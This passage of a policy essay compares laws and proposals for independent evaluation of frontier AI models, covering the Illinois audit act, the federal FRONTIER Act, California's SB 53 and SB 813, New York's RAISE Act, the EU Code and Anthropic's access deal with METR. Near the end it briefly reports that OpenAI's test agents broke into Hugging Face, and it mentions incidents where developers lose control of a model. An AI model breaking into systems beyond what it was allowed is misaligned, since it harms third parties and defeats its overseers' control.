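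Suppose the developer had promised more, and its framework says that outside biologists will test every new model. In the spring, none is available. If the developer releases a model anyway, the auditor will report that it broke its framework, and explaining the shortage will not prevent a penalty. But the developer could first amend the framework to require outside tests "where practicable" and publish a justification, which need not meet any standard. The shortage would be enough for that justification, even though it could not excuse breaking the original promise.

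This is a serious weakness if the aim is to have outsiders test models. It also gives developers an incentive to promise less, since every specific commitment is another that an auditor can find them breaking. Publishing the framework works against that incentive, because journalists and competitors can compare old and new versions. Checking whether companies do what they say is also worthwhile when outsiders have no other way to tell. But the check is of honesty and organisation, and a company with a dangerous model could still pass it.

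### A federal bill that asks whether the promise is good enough

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to close this gap. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Like the Illinois act, it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it divides them by revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending over the past 36 months. It must undergo a yearly compliance audit, a requirement worded almost as in the Illinois act. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must undergo the audit and also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a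 federal licence.

The verification organisation must assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its framework. A developer with an undemanding framework would pass the compliance audit but could fail this assessment. The assessment continues throughout the year, with a report at least every six months, and covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The organisation is entitled to access the company's records, staff and systems. The text as introduced requires only continuing assessment with timely access, which an organisation could arrange from its own offices with regular visits, although press accounts have described this as placing evaluators inside the laboratories.

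The bill leaves open whether assessors must test the models. An assessor applying for a licence must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security may grant the licence only if every part of the plan is adequate. The department must also write minimum requirements for assessments. It would be odd to judge a company's safeguards without trying to get past them, so an adequate plan would probably include tests. But until the department writes its rules, nothing rules out a plan based mainly on documents and interviews.

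The standard is less absolute than the duty. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A developer cannot argue that it should be excused from assessment, but during the assessment it can argue that its model will speed up drug research enough to justify some danger. Two competent organisations could easily disagree about how to weigh an uncertain cure against a small chance of mass death. The company's reasons still affect the outcome, but somebody else now judges them, which answers part of the original complaint.

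### What follows a bad finding

Suppose that on 1 March a verification organisation concludes that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate. It sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't hold it back or soften it first. By 15 March the company must tell the organisation in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The organisation then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough. By 31 March the company must send the findings and the opinion to the department and publish the report with permitted redactions. Unlike the officials in Illinois, the department can see the full text, and it can review a redaction that it or an attorney general considers too broad.

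The model may stay on sale throughout. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to retain an organisation, refuses access or withholds its response. A year of penalties could reach $365 million, roughly a fifth of the annual revenue of a company just above the "very large" limit. But having inadequate safeguards or ignoring a recommendation is not a listed violation. A developer might meet its duty to reply by saying that it intends to do nothing. Much depends on the rules the department must write on when corrective action is mandatory.

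Only an imminent catastrophic risk can lead directly to a halt. If the organisation finds one, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, and then a final order for 90 days at a time. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. The secretary's power to issue these orders covers every developer of a frontier model, however small its revenue. A wide range of findings fall between "inadequate" and "imminent", and for these the main pressure on the company is that the public and the government know about the finding.

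The verification organisation has its own reason to be candid, because it loses its licence if models it approved turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had reported the failing and recommended an adequate correction. But the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so people harmed by a careless assessment could not recover anything from it.

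### No waiver, but a duty that might never begin

The bill contains no waiver for verification. A very large developer must still retain an assessor even if it cannot find a suitable organisation, thinks its new model is much like the last one, or fears for its secrets. The developer may impose narrowly tailored rules to protect those secrets, and the assessors must describe in their report any material limit on their work.

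The duty to retain a verification organisation, however, begins no earlier than one year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. The department must write its licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no date by which it must grant a licence. Officials who were slow, or hostile to the scheme, could therefore keep the duty from starting without refusing anything or giving a reason. Once they license one such organisation, the year runs for every very large developer, even if that organisation can serve only one of them. The provision allows for a shortage of evaluators, much as the EU's failed-search exemption does, but does so once for the whole industry. A yearly report by Congress's auditors on the number and capacity of licensed organisations would at least make a stalled start visible.

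The sponsors also narrowed the duty before they introduced the bill. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that under the June draft of the bill, CAISI would have licensed the organisations and every large frontier developer would have had to retain one. The July text requires only developers in the top tier to retain one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

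### What the bill would do to Illinois

As introduced, the bill forbids states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect children and decide what their own governments buy. Despite the word "new", the sponsors don't understand the bill to leave existing laws in place. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

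There could then be a period without any compulsory audit. The bill delays its own compliance audit until a year after enactment but doesn't delay the clause on state laws. If Congress had passed it in June 2027, for example, Illinois could not have enforced the audits due to begin in January 2028, and the federal audits would have started in June 2028 at the earliest.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November 2026 she published an outline of a new version in which federal law would be a floor, so stricter state laws would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. Under a floor, somebody has to compare state and federal laws, and it can be hard to tell which is stricter. Illinois covers a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $900 million on AI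 in three years, which the federal audit would not cover. But the federal audit would cover a company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, which Illinois does not, so each law is stricter for one of these companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide such cases, which nobody can answer until there is a text.

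Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of an audit duty, but President Trump could veto it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring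 expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company backed the bill's requirement for an independent organisation to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. CBS News described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, though the company had not endorsed the whole bill. OpenAI is one of the few companies the requirement would bind and apparently considers it workable, which makes its support useful evidence.

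### Testing by a public body before release

Both the Illinois audit and the federal assessment can take place after a model is on sale. Other proposals would have a government body test each frontier model before it goes on sale. CAISI already does this by agreement with five developers, and a law could make it mandatory. This appeals to those who distrust excuses because the developer would neither choose nor pay the tester, and couldn't cite a shortage of private evaluators.

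A duty to wait for the government needs a rule for what happens when the government is late. Under OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, CAISI would test models before release, but a developer could release its model without any other justification if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's concern about delay is reasonable, because without a deadline an agency could keep a model off the market for months without ever deciding that it was unsafe, leaving the company no decision to appeal.

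The deadline would probably expire most often for the models that most need testing. The British institute's stages of testing suggest that the work takes longest when a model's abilities have jumped. Testers could finish with a model that barely improves on its predecessor well within a 30-day limit, but a model that is suddenly much better at designing pathogens might still be in the middle of a trial with human participants on the thirtieth day, and its developer could then release it. More models would also go out untested if Congress cut CAISI's staff by half, or if four companies submitted models in the same month, even though nobody had voted to weaken the duty.

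American drug law uses both kinds of default. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after it files its application unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold, but it may not sell a new drug until the agency has approved it, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people to the drug under supervision, while a sale can expose anyone. Releasing an AI model to the public is more like selling a drug, particularly if people can download its weights and nobody can recall them. An agency's failure to respond is therefore a better reason to allow a limited release to known customers than to allow a general release.

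The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes the opposite approach to OpenAI's blueprint. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer could not avoid this duty by waiting, but release would not depend on the test results. A developer could therefore take part, receive an alarming report and still release the model lawfully, whereas under OpenAI's plan it could release the model with no report at all.

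The law could keep a deadline without letting it decide the matter. The period could start only when the agency has full access to the model, so that a developer gains nothing by handing over documents late. The agency could also be entitled to one extension if it states in writing which test is unfinished and why. The government, whose officials have no model to sell, would then have to give the reasons, and a court could review them. The extension would also need a limit, because an agency that is short of staff has its own interest in finding reasons to delay.

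### The audit clauses that earlier bills lost

Illinois was the first state to enact an audit duty for frontier developers, but California had considered one earlier. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026. The audit clause was still in the bill when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, although people sometimes say it had been removed. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous.

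A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in September, shortly before passing the bill. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, which the final text omits. Legislators don't have to give reasons for an amendment, so any explanation is partly a guess. Technology companies had argued in several such debates that compulsory audits were too burdensome, and the sponsors of SB 53 needed a bill that the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 would sign. He signed it even though, like SB 1047, it relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so size limits evidently troubled him less when the duties attached to them were lighter.

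This history counts against the idea that audit clauses fail because they are unworkable. Legislatures removed the clauses before any state had tried them, and Illinois enacted nearly the same duty a year later. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The earlier bills show that the audit is among the first things sponsors give up when they need votes or a signature. Sponsors might sometimes have to accept an exemption to keep the duty. An audit clause that excused developers during a real shortage of auditors would have been weaker than the one in the early SB 53, but stronger than the final law, which has no audit clause.

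### Fixed duties in a young science

Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act writes specific tests into the statute. There is a good argument against doing so, because a law that prescribes tests today could oblige companies to run useless ones in three years. The Illinois act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can change without an amendment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, an applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the department must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete.

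Flexibility also creates a problem because there is not yet a generally accepted way to audit the safety of a frontier model. The first auditors in Illinois will largely make up the standard, and the companies they audit will choose them. A duty that nobody can refuse does little good if a developer can satisfy it by hiring the least demanding firm. The federal licence addresses this better than anything in the Illinois act because an official would examine a firm's methods before a developer could hire it, though this requires officials who can tell good methods from bad ones.

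Because the science of evaluation is young, a duty without the EU's exemption may also leave developers with no choice but to hire weak evaluators. That risk is smaller for auditing whether staff followed a procedure, which is fairly ordinary work, than for judging whether catastrophic risk is acceptable. In this respect, the Illinois duty is easier to defend without exemptions than the more ambitious federal one.

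### Cost, and who benefits from it

Industry's best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws of every kind, more than a hundred of which passed in 2025 alone, and provides almost no information about the cost of a yearly audit of a few very large companies.

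The association's president, Matt Schruers, has a stronger point about duplication. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning at a debate that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. Small businesses do not have to undergo these audits, but a large developer could soon have an audit in Illinois, outside evaluation under the EU Code and an auditor under the White House Accord, each covering different questions. The Illinois clause on federal equivalents would remove some of this duplication if an equivalent ever existed. The audits would cause much less delay than compulsory testing before release, because a company can launch a model while its auditors are still working.

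The revenue thresholds largely weaken some critics' suspicion that large developers welcome costly rules because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for them. A start-up with no revenue owes no audit in Illinois, and a challenger needs a federal verification organisation only once its revenue passes $5 billion. If anything, the fixed costs fall only on the incumbents. OpenAI may support federal assessment more because a single national rule could replace several state ones, though its stated reason is that the risks are serious and will not stay confined to a few laboratories.

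Incumbents might gain more by influencing where the thresholds are set. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years, and lets it raise them but not lower them. A company that could not persuade anyone to excuse it could still lobby for a threshold just above its own size. That would be harder than writing a justification for one model, since the department would have to follow a public procedure and publish its reasons, and the change would apply to everyone. But if the lobbying succeeded, the company would be free of the duty for all its models.

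### Developers just below the line

When size is the only ground for exemption, it matters a great deal whether size tracks danger. CSIS cited estimates that put about fifteen models between the EU's threshold and the American one. If one of them could help someone make a biological weapon, neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill would require its developer to get an outside audit because of that model. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to both, and it gets stronger with time because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing power. The FRONTIER Act directs the department to consider these efficiency gains when it sets the thresholds, but this is hard to do because the gains are a reason to lower a computing-power threshold and the department may only raise it.

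The money limits leave a different gap. A laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would owe no audit in Illinois and neither an audit nor an assessment under the federal bill, which imposes those duties only on developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending limit. The emergency powers would still apply, but they depend on somebody knowing that a risk is imminent, and nobody outside the company would have examined the model. A legislature that cared more about capability than commercial success could impose the duties on developers that exceed either limit.

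Supporters can fairly reply that every threshold leaves some developers out, and that a clear one with known gaps is better than a flexible one that the largest companies can argue their way out of. The EU lets the AI Office designate models below its threshold, and an American law could address the gaps by letting an official do the same when a smaller model proves unusually capable. This discretion could only add developers to the duty, so it would give them no new excuse, and the official would have to justify each addition.

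## The case for letting developers decide and disclose

If a law requires outside evaluation but sets thresholds or lists exemptions, the legislature has to guess in advance which models outsiders should examine. The third main view is that the developer should decide this for each model, because it knows the model best, and that the law should at most require it to disclose its choice. California and New York treat outside evaluation this way, and much of the industry has argued for it.

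### Why a developer might choose better than a statute

A developer's staff know what data went into a model, have followed it through training and have the results of every earlier test. An outside team that arrives four weeks before release has to learn all this first. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says in its August 2025 report that outside assessments complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it. Supporters of mandatory outside evaluation would agree, since the EU Code requires it in addition to the company's tests. The developer's greater knowledge is a reason to keep internal tests, but it doesn't show that outside ones should be optional.

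A better argument is that outsiders can do different jobs, and the most useful one depends on the model. The Forum describes three. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or checking the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. They can assess robustness by testing the model with their own methods, which may include trying to break its safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's team with skills or staff it lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for the company's own use. For a model far from any dangerous ability, confirming a few results may be enough. A model that has such an ability, or is close to it, may also need outsiders to test it with their own methods.

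A statute that requires only an "external evaluation" lets the company pick the cheapest of these. Suppose a developer checks whether its model could help with biological weapons by asking it textbook questions about microbiology. It hires an outside firm, which asks the same questions and gets the same score. The developer has complied and the score is accurate, but nobody has learned whether the model could help anyone make a weapon. Critics of a fixed duty fear that it would lead to many uninformative evaluations like this one, each taking time from engineers who could have been improving the company's own tests. A developer that chose freely might have asked for a review of the test's design, which would have exposed the problem.

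The science is too unsettled for legislators to prevent this by prescribing a method. The Frontier Model Forum points out that there are no technical standards for testing the abilities of frontier models, so assessors design their tests differently and readers struggle to compare the results. Every method also misses some problems. A reviewer who reads only the test plan will miss errors that appear when the test runs, and a team that attacks the safeguards may miss a way around them that users discover after release. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, praised the EU Code's safety rules for focusing on results and leaving developers free to choose their methods.

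These are good reasons to leave the method open, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide whether anyone outside tests the model at all. The Forum's own account of confirmation counts against giving developers that choice. The Forum found that rerunning a developer's tests often reveals "subtle but important issues" that the people who knew the model best had missed, such as mistakes in the original run, scores that shift with small changes in wording, and biased marking.

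Left to itself, a developer will also tend to pay for outsiders with skills it needs and keep out those who might contradict it. It has less to gain from someone who checks its conclusions, since the best outcome is agreement and the worst is a delayed launch. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, but the developer's own tests determine how close the model seems to be. If those tests understate the model's ability, the developer will see no need for the people who could have corrected them. The Forum also counts a developer's own staff as possible assessors of robustness, provided they are independent enough of the team that ran the main tests, so a company could consider that assessment done without involving any outsiders.

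### What Microsoft asked the EU to change

Microsoft applied similar reasoning to the EU Code in two unsigned papers. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists the company's German subsidiary as the source of both. The subsidiary sent them to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

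The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to the access that outside evaluators would get after a model's release. The second draft would have had developers give evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to the model, on request. Microsoft replied that developers normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other approaches too, such as outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). Bounties can involve many more people than selective access does, but participants usually work with the public product, whose refusals hide what the model can do.

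In April, Microsoft went further in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asking the drafters to make outside assessment optional both before and after release. The company argued that there were few good assessors and no established way to tell a valid outside test from a poor one, so requiring outside assessment would use up limited safety resources for no clear benefit. Under its proposal, the Code would have encouraged outside assessment before release only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors.

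A large developer with its own biologists and security specialists would rarely meet the condition about expertise, so the Code would not even have encouraged it to seek an outside opinion, however dangerous its model. In the Forum's terms, Microsoft's proposal kept supplementation and dropped confirmation and robustness. It treated outside evaluators as a source of skills, but the main argument for requiring independent evaluation is that the evaluators have no stake in the launch.

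Microsoft also wanted to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every developer must assess, because manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model. Manipulation is one of the four risks for which the final Code always requires outside evaluators, unless an exemption applies. Microsoft asked the drafters to drop the required credentials, such as a doctorate, for internal testers and relax them for outside testers, because nobody had shown which credentials predict good work. It also wanted reporting of near-misses to be voluntary.

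The drafters kept the duty and left manipulation on the list, but Microsoft still signed the Code, which suggests that it could accept the duty, at least with the exemptions. Other organisations disagreed about how strict the Code should be. Google's German subsidiary filed six papers on it, and Lobbyregister (2025) records its stated aim as obligations that developers can implement and that match the act. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, complained that the draft Microsoft found too demanding had already weakened outside audits.

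### Disclosure in California and New York

Industry had more success in California. In September 2025, committee staff at the California State Assembly wrote that the sponsors of SB 53 had dropped its audit clause "to address opposition concerns". The bill's opponents that July included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress (California State Assembly, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade organisations also opposed the bill unless it was amended.

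The final act requires a large developer to disclose its use of third parties in two places. The developer's published safety framework must describe its approach to using them to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used none has to disclose that but does not have to give a reason. The act also does not expressly require developers to name the evaluators they used or to describe how much time and access those evaluators had.

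Suppose one company reports that two outside teams tested its new model for biological and cyber risks, and another reports that no outsiders took part. Readers learn something useful from the difference, but they can't tell why the second company had no outside evaluators. It may have looked for them and failed, judged its model harmless, or wanted to launch a month sooner. The act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call for standardised and objective reporting, yet each developer can write as much or as little as it likes about outside evaluation.

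The duty is somewhat stronger because California, like Illinois, requires a developer to follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a developer does not comply with the act (Governor of California, 2025). A developer may drop a promise of outside tests if it publishes a justification within 30 days, but a developer that never promised them does not have to explain why.

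Supporters can defend disclosure as a first step. The act directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, so legislators could compare several companies' reports and learn which outside tests find problems before requiring any of them. The state also receives some information that the public doesn't. According to the official digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and can do so confidentially. These summaries help the state learn, but they still come from the developers.

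After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the New York legislature amended it to follow California's text closely, including on outside evaluators. The act is stricter than California's law on some other matters. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish a yearly report. The office could draw attention to a developer that never uses outside evaluators, although this would not in itself breach the act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of what the office will do.

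### A reward for choosing an audit

California has since tried to encourage outside assessment. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. A law firm's guide on Mondaq describes them as the first state laws on who may audit AI systems, and stresses that neither requires developers to have an audit.

The register under AB 1405 is for auditors who check compliance with state law. They must describe their services and procedures, keep their reports for at least ten years, and not take part in audits where a financial or other interest would compromise their judgement. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering. The guide gives two dates for the register's opening, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

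SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in AI risks can apply to the state for designation as an independent verification organisation. A developer audited under the law gets a modest benefit if someone sues it over harm caused by its model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for carelessness. The developer could use the audit as evidence that it had taken care, which the court could weigh against the other evidence. A court might have considered the audit even without the new law, so the reward may be mostly reassurance. The audit could also help the hospital if the auditor had warned of the weakness and the developer had ignored the warning. A stronger reward, such as immunity from the claim, would attract more developers,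 but it would leave the hospital without compensation if the auditor had done a poor job.

The state must also limit duplicate work by letting developers reuse assessments made for similar purposes. Mondaq's guide mentions audits under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and SOC 2, which covers a company's controls over data and security. Somebody must check what an earlier assessment left out before a developer can reuse it. The gap could be large, because an organisation can pass either audit without anyone testing whether its model could help to make a weapon.

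SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. The state then has until 1 May to publish its criteria for designation. No developer could therefore have earned the reward by December 2026.

### The November report and compulsory testing

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts for stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the four proposals they had to consider. One would require frontier developers to host a verification organisation on site for regular audits and evaluations, and another would have these organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The other two concerned an emergency "kill switch" and wider reporting of incidents in which developers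 lose control of a model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order did not impose any of these measures itself and gave the experts until 16 November to make recommendations.

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. A developer could then no longer decline outside evaluation and merely disclose that it had.

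The report is less clear on compulsory embedding. The governor's list of recommendations and the longer one in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* both include compulsory independent testing, but neither includes a duty to host evaluators on site. Testing a model throughout training would be difficult without people close to the work, so embedding might follow in practice. But a law could instead let evaluators visit at fixed stages or connect remotely, which a company that objects to hosting them permanently would find much easier to accept.

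Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes the California report's concern, shared by the industry, that auditors might produce "regulatory theater" instead of assessing risk accurately. Microsoft had cited the lack of proven methods as a reason to keep outside assessment voluntary. The California report instead recommends that the state control auditors more closely by licensing verification organisations, revoking the licences of those that lack independence or skill, and considering whether to assign evaluators to companies itself. It also recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing, which makes sense only if audits are mandatory, since a surcharge would discourage voluntary ones.

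These measures would make it harder to hire a lenient auditor, but they would not supply the missing science. State officials would have to write baseline standards, drawing partly on national and international ones. If the baseline standards were weak, audits would still be a formality, even when the auditors were strictly licensed.

The recommendations were not binding at the start of December 2026, because California's legislators could introduce bills on the subject only from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory testing. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation but did not endorse a particular requirement.

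### The pledges of September 2026

While California was considering a mandate, two developers voluntarily offered more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. According to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

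Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data.

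METR was then the only evaluator with this much freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers in Anthropic's system. Middle-tier evaluators may publish without permission but see less than METR does. Bottom-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic assigns evaluators to tiers. Under California's disclosure rule, it could truthfully report that all of them were involved, and readers might not realise that some needed its consent to publish an unwelcome finding.

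OpenAI's pledge was slower to take effect. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described it as a promise to introduce a similar approach.

Six companies made a further promise when they signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The auditor is supposed to provide an outside check on what management reports to the board. If the auditors look mainly at internal controls, all six companies could be audited without any new testing of their models.

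Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, four weeks before the deadline for bringing in an auditor. A company that missed that deadline would break its promise to the president, who might well be angry, but it would not have to publish an explanation.

### If a company can change its mind

Anthropic gave METR the most extensive access to a frontier developer in 2026 under a voluntary pledge. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not entitle any evaluator to such access. Defenders of discretion can fairly argue that a company will be more open with an evaluator it chose than with one it must admit. A pledge that works also makes it harder for competitors to claim that such access is impossible. But a bill for compulsory assessment was already before Congress when Amodei made his proposal, and OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.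 A developer might offer less access if no legislature were threatening to require it.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, even after METR's team concluded that the company should stop using a new model internally. The state disclosure laws would not require Anthropic to explain why unless it had promised the access in its published framework. Its motive to end the arrangement would be strongest just after the evaluators had found something serious.

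METR's freedom to publish is some protection, because it could report the finding and its own departure, though not anything that happened after it left. Even without such a break, evaluators have to think about whether a company will want them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

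Defenders answer that even if no law required an explanation, a developer that broke its promise would lose reputation and customers and might face lawsuits. Its reputation would suffer first. If METR abruptly stopped working with Anthropic, journalists, staff and competitors would ask why, and silence would look bad. A company that never invited outside evaluators faces much less pressure, because its report would contain the same short sentence about them every time and nobody would have a particular reason to ask about it.

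Customers and investors can ask for more than the law requires. The guide on Mondaq advises investors to look into any AI company that has no record of an audit or has left an auditor's findings unresolved. It also tells developers to document their decisions about voluntary audits. A careful company may therefore write down its reasons even where no law requires it. A large bank could insist on seeing those reasons before signing a contract, but a small firm that depends on the model usually could not.

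However, buyers mainly protect themselves. A bank wants a model that keeps its data safe and gives correct answers. If the model also helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Customers have little reason to pay for tests that protect these people, so the market will tend to supply too few such tests, even if every buyer is well informed.

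Liability is supposed to correct this by making the developer pay for harm to strangers. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit shows that a state can pursue a developer for what happens during testing without a law requiring outside evaluation. But it came four months after the attack, and the state still has to prove its case. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it take the full harm into account.

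Liability may even discourage testing. If an outside evaluator warns a company of a danger that later causes harm, the report becomes evidence against the company, while a company that never commissioned one can more easily claim it did not know. SB 813 counters this by letting an audit count in the developer's favour. But the developer still chooses whether to have an audit, and is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result.

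## Are there enough qualified and independent evaluators?

The EU Code lets a signatory release a model without outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. In late 2026, a developer's claim that it could not appoint one was plausible for some risks but hard to believe for others. There are few evaluators, but also few developers that need them. Developers also cause part of the shortage, since they decide how much notice to give evaluators and what terms to offer.

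### Who can test a frontier model

California's register of auditors has not opened yet, so estimates of the field's size come from people who follow it closely. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent verification organisations. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has twelve members. One of them, CDT, is mainly an advocacy group, so not every member could evaluate a model at short notice.

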